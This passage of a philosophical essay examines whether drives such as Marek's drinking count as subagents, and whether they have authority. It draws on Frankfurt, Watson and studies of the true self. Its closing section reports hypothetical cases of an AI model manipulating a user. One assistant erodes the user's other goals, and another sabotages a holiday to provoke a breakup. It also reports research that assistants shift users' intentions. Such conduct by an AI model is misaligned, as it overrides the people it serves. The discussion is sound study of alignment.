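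A system can respond to words without responding to reasons. The hidden observer's pain ratings changed when a hypnotist described the observer differently, but the description gave it no reason to feel less pain. Levin likewise distinguishes a system that understands an argument from one that merely reacts to a signal.

The chaplain and two officers have argued with Emil for hours without changing his mind, but that doesn't settle whether he fails too. To find out whether he is responding to reasons, someone would have to change a fact that those reasons depend on. If he is, he should refuse a safe job loading shells for the army but accept a court's offer of work in a civilian hospital. If he refused the hospital work as well and could not say why, his refusal would look more like Ines's checking.

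Marek is harder to classify. He responds to reasons about *means*, since he goes elsewhere when a shop is shut, but reasons about whether drink is *worth having* seem to affect him much less. If the condition requires responding only to reasons about means, an addiction like his passes. If it also requires responding to reasons about worth, many addictions fail, but so may a father's love for his son, since the father would not stop loving him even if someone made a good case against it.

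It is also unclear which part of a person an argument persuades. If a doctor talks Marek out of drinking tonight, the argument may have weakened the drive, or the drive may be as strong as ever but outweighed by his other wishes. In the preprint, Levin speculates that people may use their ability to understand other minds to estimate how much agency the parts of their own mind have. But Marek could misjudge how much agency his drive has, just as a person can overestimate the agency of a thermostat.

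Finally, this condition conflicts with the test it is meant to repair. Levin and Resnik count openness to a change of goal as a mark of intelligence, whereas an agent passes the invariance test by keeping the same goal. The two can be combined only by requiring the goal to stay the same under irrelevant changes and to change in response to relevant ones. An observer then has to decide which changes are relevant, as Leila's friends did when they accepted grief as a reason to want company and rejected the position of an email.

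### Offering something attractive

The last repair expands the set of interventions instead of adding a condition on the drive. A test that uses only penalties shows how much someone will put up with to get something, but not what they would do if they had a good alternative. For example, a rat in a bare cage with a cocaine lever has very little else to do.

Many verdicts change when the subject is offered an alternative. Most rats gave up cocaine for saccharin, and many patients stayed off drugs when someone paid them to. *Inflexible habitual decision-making during choice between cocaine and a nondrug alternative* notes that this sensitivity to alternatives is hard to reconcile with the theory that addiction is a compulsive habit. But as its title indicates, the choice itself can be habitual. A rat that takes saccharin out of habit may not want it more than cocaine, so an experimenter should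 devalue the alternative as well.

Some addictions still pass the test. Perry, Westenbroek and Becker (2013), in *The Development of a Preference for Cocaine over Food Identifies Individual Rats*, gave rats a choice between cocaine and palatable food pellets. Some came to prefer cocaine, and those were the rats that showed addiction-like behaviour. "Cocaine before food" could therefore pass in those animals.

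Emil should also pass if he turns down a commission that comes with a flat and a pension. He doesn't abandon his goal when he accepts the hospital job, because the job lets him avoid killing. An observer must therefore say beforehand whether each offer competes with the goal or is a new way to achieve it. This is difficult in Marek's case, because another fast relief from misery would compete with his goal if he seeks alcohol but serve it if he seeks relief.

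*Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) distinguishes two ways to make a causal generalisation more stable. One is to increase its *breadth*, the range of situations in which it holds. "This gene causes risk-taking" has more breadth than "this gene causes bungee-jumping", which holds only where people can afford to bungee-jump and live near somewhere that offers it. The other is to increase its *guidance* by naming the condition that makes the difference, as "low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" does. That claim holds in the same situations as "cholesterol causes heart disease", so it has more guidance but no more breadth.

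Descriptions of goals can be improved in both ways. "Marek wants relief" may be broader than "Marek wants vodka". "This rat wants cocaine when there is no saccharin" is no broader than "this rat wants cocaine", but an experimenter can use it to decide what to put in the cage. If a drive can pass the test only with such a condition attached, its goal holds in a narrow range of situations, however accurately we describe that range, which is a reason to report the range along with the verdict.

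Requiring a goal to persist when alternatives are offered also produces false negatives, because people will set aside most goals for a good enough offer. A devoted pianist will skip practice for her sister's wedding, and Anna might stay in a noisy room all evening for €1,000. Petra wishes to quit smoking, but every Monday she finds a cigarette more attractive. So the condition makes the test even more likely to miss wishes like hers, which it already tended to miss.

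Comparing each reward with a penalty of the same size can limit this problem. Suppose Marek keeps drinking for a month despite an immediate €20 fine for each day he drinks. The next month, he instead earns €20 for each sober day, also paid immediately. Drinking costs him €20 a day in both months, so if he drinks despite the fines but stops for the reward, a simple ranking of vodka against money can't explain the difference. Matching the amounts also prevents a tester from deciding the result by offering a larger reward. The comparison is still imperfect, because people may feel a loss more than an equal gain, and the fines leave Marek poorer.

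### The cases side by side

In this table, the plain test includes changes in circumstances, framing and penalties, but doesn't offer attractive alternatives. "No evidence" means that none of the experiments discussed so far bears directly on the question. The verdicts on invented people follow from their stories.

| Case | Plain test | Varied means | Separately changeable | Responds to reasons | Attractive alternatives |
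|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's wish for quiet (invented) | passes | passes | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Hidden observer | fails when the wording changes | no evidence | no evidence | follows suggestions; no evidence on arguments | no evidence |
| Identities in DID | no evidence on goals | no evidence | some learned likes carry over | no evidence | no evidence |
| Rats with a long history of cocaine | about a fifth pass under shock | mixed: some press from habit, others solve new puzzles | partly separate cells, in other experiments | argument impossible | most fail; no evidence for cocaine in shock-resistant rats |
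| Long-standing human addictions | many pass | seeking may pass where routine use fails | no evidence | mixed | many fail while payments last |
| Compulsive avoidance in OCD | depends on the goal named | no evidence | no evidence | fails in patients who know the act is pointless | no evidence |
| Petra's wish to quit (invented) | passes well in advance, fails near a cigarette | passes if she moves her meeting | changing the rewards can't show this | not tested | fails near a cigarette |
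| Inner rational agent | no evidence, since economists assume its constancy | no evidence | no evidence | reasons well by assumption | no evidence |
| Emil's refusal (invented) | passes | passes if he uses other ways to refuse | probably fails | passes if relevant facts move him | passes if he declines the commission |

No experiment has put the same people or animals through all of these changes, so a row can combine results from individuals who might have behaved quite differently. The compulsion row has especially little evidence behind it, because the electrode experiments gave patients no other way to find relief and no reward for holding back.

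Varied means and attractive alternatives are the most useful conditions to add, because an experimenter can apply both without deciding which reasons are good. They would exclude a response that a cue triggers regardless of its outcome, and would exclude "the drug before anything else" in most of the rats and many of the patients. Emil's refusal to kill would pass. Marek's drive to drink would also pass if he turned down prompt, sizeable rewards for staying sober and kept finding new ways to get vodka. We would then have as much reason to call his drive an agent as to call Emil's refusal one.

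## Whether a drive that passes should be served

Even if Marek's drive to drink meets the stricter conditions, so that he contains an agent that wants vodka, it doesn't follow that anyone should satisfy it. A burglar in Marek's house would also be an agent, with a stable goal and several ways to get at the silver, and Marek could recognise this without owing him anything.

The objection that the test favours addictions combines the question of whether a drive exists as an agent with the question of whether it has *authority*, meaning that its goal should count for more than competing goals in deciding what the person gets. Someone who thinks Marek's wish to play the piano matters more than his drinking is making a claim about authority, which the test does not measure. So the test may correctly identify his addiction as a subagent, and the error may come only from reading the results as a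 ranking of drives by authority.

This answers half of the objection. The wish to play also failed the test, and if a part of Marek does want to play, the test gives a wrong result about whether the wish exists, whatever the wish is worth. This error also affects the ranking, because a helper who relies on the test to identify Marek's goals will never ask how much a missing one should count.

Passing the test doesn't show that the drive has interests of its own, which would give it a claim like another person's. We do know that Marek himself suffers from the craving.

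Whether the drive is an agent still matters for how to deal with it. If Marek drinks out of habit in a particular chair, moving the chair may help, but if he has a goal and can plan around obstacles, he will respond to a locked cellar by going to the bus station for a drink.

### Wanting to be moved by a desire

In a 1971 essay reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed an influential account of which desires are a person's own. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. His account depends on one kind of second-order desire, the *second-order volition*, which is a wish for a particular desire to be what moves one to act.

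Frankfurt imagines three addicts with the same physiological condition and equally irresistible cravings.

| | What he wants his will to be | How Frankfurt describes him |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | wants his desire to refrain to win | takes the drug against his will |
| Wanton addict | doesn't care which desire wins | has no stake in the conflict |
| Willing addict | wants the craving to move him, and would revive it if it faded | takes the drug freely |

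Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain. Both desires are literally his, but he identifies with the desire to refrain and so makes it more truly his own. The unwilling, willing and wanton addicts might all keep taking the drug through the same changes in price, company and penalty. Their cravings would then get the same result on the invariance test, although on Frankfurt's account each man relates to his craving very differently.

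In *Addiction, Compulsion, and Weakness of the Will*, Henden objects that real addicts respond to incentives too readily for their desires to be irresistible. But the distinction between the three men doesn't depend on irresistible desires. Marek may be able to resist vodka and still wish, when he fails, that he had acted on a different desire. He resembles the unwilling addict because he would much rather play the piano than be a drinker, so the account supports serving his desire to play, even though he has practised for only nine days.

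Frankfurt was writing about free will, though, not about what other people should provide. The willing addict's craving is his own, but a friend who sees that the drug is killing him may still have good reason not to supply it.

Second-order volitions are also less reliable guides than they seem. Frankfurt concedes that a person may form them on a whim, without thinking seriously about what is at stake. Marek might watch a film about a recovering alcoholic, want all evening to be free of his craving, and forget that wish by morning. It would be odd for that wish to determine what he should get for the rest of his life.

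Requiring a second-order volition to last would apply the invariance test one level up, but it would not rule out lasting volitions that other people have imposed. Watson mentions the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people from birth to want the lives it assigns them. They may be moved by exactly the desires they want to be moved by, and their contentment may survive almost any change of circumstances.

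Appealing to second-order desires also leads to a regress. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asks why anyone should side with a second-order desire, which is only another desire. To add one to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". A third-order desire could support it, but would need support in turn. Frankfurt replies that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire, which leaves no further question to ask. Watson answers that the commitment, rather than a higher-order desire, then settles which desire the person sides with, and that people can commit themselves directly to a course of action without first considering their desires.

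### Wanting something and thinking it good

Watson distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. A person's values are, roughly, the aims and principles that, when calm and not deceiving themselves, they would say make for a good and defensible life. People act unfreely when their desires prevent them from doing what they most value.

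Lasting desires can conflict with values too. Watson compares two men who abstain from sex. The first thinks sex has some value but that a celibate life would suit him better, so he gives up something he values. The second believes his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no reason to satisfy them. His desires may be just as persistent as the first man's.

Watson describes appetites and passions as sources of motivation that persist whatever the person judges to be good, which explains how a drive could pass the test and still lack authority. If Marek's drive to drink continues regardless of his judgement, that is some evidence that it is separate from the rest of him, but also a reason to doubt that it represents what he values.

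A desire can still have authority even if it doesn't depend on a person's judgement. Hunger persists whatever people think of it, yet most people value eating for pleasure and would be sorry to lose their appetite, even if a tasteless capsule gave them all the nourishment they needed. Marek's drive to drink lacks authority only if, on reflection, he doesn't value what it aims at, or values it less than what he loses by drinking.

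Even a desire Marek doesn't value gives him a reason to do something about it, because it is unpleasant to have. Watson points out that this is only a reason to get rid of the desire, and satisfying it is one of several ways to do that. A drink would relieve Marek's craving tonight, but a medicine might too, and the craving alone gives a helper no reason to prefer the drink.

The account works best when a person's judgement stays the same while their desires pull against it. According to Henden, some addicts still think that they should abstain while taking the drug. But Watson acknowledges that a desire can also affect a person's judgement while it lasts. On Monday morning, Petra may sincerely think a cigarette is worth having. Watson's appeal to a cool moment favours her view on Sunday evening. The appeal is therefore open to the objection that Infante and colleagues raised about Joe's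 regret, that it treats one context as the real one.

A judgement can also sound like a value without being one. Watson describes someone who grew up believing that divorce is always wrong and still feels guilty at the thought of it, though they no longer see any reason to stay married. "Divorce is wicked" expresses this person's upbringing rather than their present judgement. But someone whose upbringing also shaped their present judgement would pass Watson's test, and Watson later admitted that his account has the same difficulty with indoctrination as Frankfurt's.

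Subagents raise a further problem. Watson calls a person's values their *standpoint* and allows that someone may have more than one, but is inclined to think that a person split severely enough between standpoints has none. Suppose the part of Marek that drinks has values of its own and argues calmly that a short convivial life is better than a long careful one. The question of what Marek values would then have two answers, and Watson's account gives no way to choose between them.

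### What a person cares about

Another approach is to ask what matters to the person. The encyclopedia article *Harry Frankfurt* says he also held that caring about something makes it important to a person, even if it wasn't before. A person can want something without caring about it. If Marek would be relieved to wake up with no interest in vodka, but sad to wake up with none in music, he cares about music and merely wants vodka.

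If caring about something is enough to make it important to a person, then wishes that rarely show in behaviour can count, even though the invariance test tends to miss them. This account also explains why a brief craving seldom counts for much. But people can care about things that are bad for them, and other people can get them to. After a few months of flattery and lost sleep, a recruit may come to care more about a cult than about her children. The cult is then important to her, and the account alone gives her family no reason to resist. It also supports serving a willing addict's desire for the drug if he cares about little else.

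### Where people locate the true self

According to Frankfurt, Watson and the caring view, authority comes from the person's own attitudes. Experiments suggest that people rely partly on their own morals when they decide which side of somebody else is the real one.

In a 2014 paper, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked participants whether changes in a stranger came from the person's *true self*, the deepest part of them, or from a *surface self* they had picked up from society and other people. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025), Lee and Feldman repeated two of the experiments with 803 Americans. One of the stories was about alcoholism. When the person had changed for the better, 65% of participants attributed the change to the true self, compared with 35% when the person had changed for the worse.

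The pattern held for six of the eight moral changes in the replication. A story about a romantic partner showed no clear difference, and one about a boss showed the opposite pattern. On average, participants attributed 2.7 of four good changes to the true self and 2.1 of four bad ones, so the tendency is real but far from universal.

Which changes counted as good depended on who was judging. In the second experiment, some people changed in ways that liberals tend to favour, such as from sexist to egalitarian, and others in ways that conservatives tend to favour, such as from unpatriotic to patriotic. On a nine-point scale, liberals rated the liberal changes as closer to the true self (6.1 against 4.9), and conservatives did the same for the conservative changes (6.6 against 5.6).

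Another experiment in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) is closer to the question of subagents because it concerns a single inner conflict. Some participants read about a man who desired other men but believed on reflection that homosexuality was wrong. Others read about a man who felt distaste for homosexuality but believed on reflection that it was acceptable. Liberals tended to attribute only the accepting belief to the true self, and conservatives only the disapproving one, so participants did not always identify the true self with reflection.

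Newman and colleagues found a similar pattern in how people use the word "value", on which Watson's account depends. They told each of 54 students one of two stories about a man called Jim. In the first, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes gives in to a pull towards discrimination. In the second, he believes in discrimination but sometimes gives in to a pull towards equality. In both stories he wishes the pull would go away, so on Watson's account he doesn't value what it draws him to. Yet the students were more inclined to agree that Jim valued equality in the second story than that he valued discrimination in the first.

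Judgements about weakness of will followed the same pattern. In one story, an assassin decides to give up killing and then kills again for money. In another, he decides to go on killing but gives in to his conscience and looks for peaceful work. He breaks a resolution in both stories, but participants were much less willing to call him weak-willed when he broke the resolution to go on killing.

Earp, Skorburg and colleagues (2019), in *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, applied these ideas to drug use. In one experiment, 1,178 participants read about people whose character changed because they started or stopped taking a recreational drug or a medicine. Higher numbers mean participants thought the person had moved further from their true self.

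| What happened | Average distance from the true self |
|---|---|
| Started a recreational drug and became morally worse | 81 |
| Stopped a medicine and became morally worse | 64 |
| Started a medicine and became morally better | 38 |
| Stopped a recreational drug and became morally better | 27 |

Starting a medicine reduced the distance and stopping one increased it, the opposite of what we would expect if people simply thought that drugs hide the true self. This experiment can't fully separate the effect of the drug's reputation from that of the change in character, since taking the drug made people worse only when it was recreational. After two further experiments, Earp and colleagues concluded that the change in character was the main influence.

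### Does the test choose the wrong agent?

These results cast doubt on the feeling that the wrong side of Marek passed the test. In another case, Viktor collects debts for a gang. He has resolved to be ruthless and despises himself for being soft, but he keeps letting poor families off. The gang beats him, docks his pay and moves him to another district. He still lets families off, and when the gang starts checking his accounts, he reports that the families have moved away.

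Viktor's mercy passes the test just as Marek's drinking does. It persists through changes of place and penalty, he finds new means when the old ones fail, and he wishes he could stop. Yet many people would accept the mercy as the real Viktor but deny that the drinking is the real Marek. Frankfurt's account gives no basis for treating the two differently, because both men reject the desire that moves them. The obvious difference is that mercy is good and ruinous drinking isn't.

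That is a good reason to encourage Viktor's mercy and discourage Marek's drinking. But it is a judgement about what is worth doing, so it isn't evidence that the test misidentified the agents in either man.

The experiments don't refute Frankfurt or Watson. The participants judged strangers in short stories, and a philosopher can define "valuing" more strictly than most people use the word. But anyone who applies Watson's definition to another person has to decide which of that person's statements came from a cool moment. An observer who disapproves of drinking may too readily assume that Marek was thinking clearly when he promised to stop, and deceiving himself when he said he liked his life as it was.

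### Helping someone whose parts disagree

Friends can often leave such questions open, but an AI assistant that acts for someone has to settle them in practice. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self unalignment problem*, argue that most proposals for making AI systems do what people want neglect that different parts of a person want different things. They describe two ways an assistant could go wrong.

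In the first example, someone asks for help to be more productive at work, and the assistant makes them care less about friends, family, sport and art. It has done what the person asked at the expense of their other goals. In the second example, someone asks for a nice place to go on holiday with their partner. The assistant predicts that, after years of reflection, this person would want to leave the partner, so it books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. The assistant has replaced the person's own way of settling inner conflicts with its prediction of the result.

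Kulveit and Hadshar argue that consulting people's wishes about their wishes, as Frankfurt's account suggests, can simply move the conflict up a level, where there may be several stable ways to settle it. One reader commented that this needn't matter, since many of the outcomes could be good if people trusted the process that led to them. The response was that a process nobody understands may lead to a bad outcome.

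Letting the parts bargain has its own risk. Kulveit and Hadshar suspect that some bargaining schemes would favour parts whose values are easy to compute. "More vodka" is a much simpler goal than "a life with music in it", and the invariance test may also favour it, because an observer can more easily see whether a simple goal has stayed the same. A shopping app that treated purchases as preferences would make the same mistake about Marek. It would go on recommending vodka because he had bought hundreds of bottles and only one keyboard.

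An assistant may also change what people want. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that a system built to satisfy people's intentions will tend to change those intentions, because that can be the easiest way to satisfy them. In their simulations of simple learning agents, a system could shift people's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. These toy models show that such a shift is possible, but not how likely it is in real users.

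If Mitelut and colleagues are right, the goals most at risk are presumably those that are already easy to change. An assistant might find it hard to talk Marek out of drinking and easy to let his interest in the piano fade. It would then have fewer of his wishes to satisfy, and its record of satisfying them would improve.

Mitelut and colleagues suggest setting fixed limits on how far a system may influence people's values. Such limits could protect Marek's wish to play, but they would also protect his drive to drink, which he may want help changing. To allow influence on the drinking but not on the playing, the designers would have to decide which of his goals has authority, and they could not learn that from how well each goal had withstood change.
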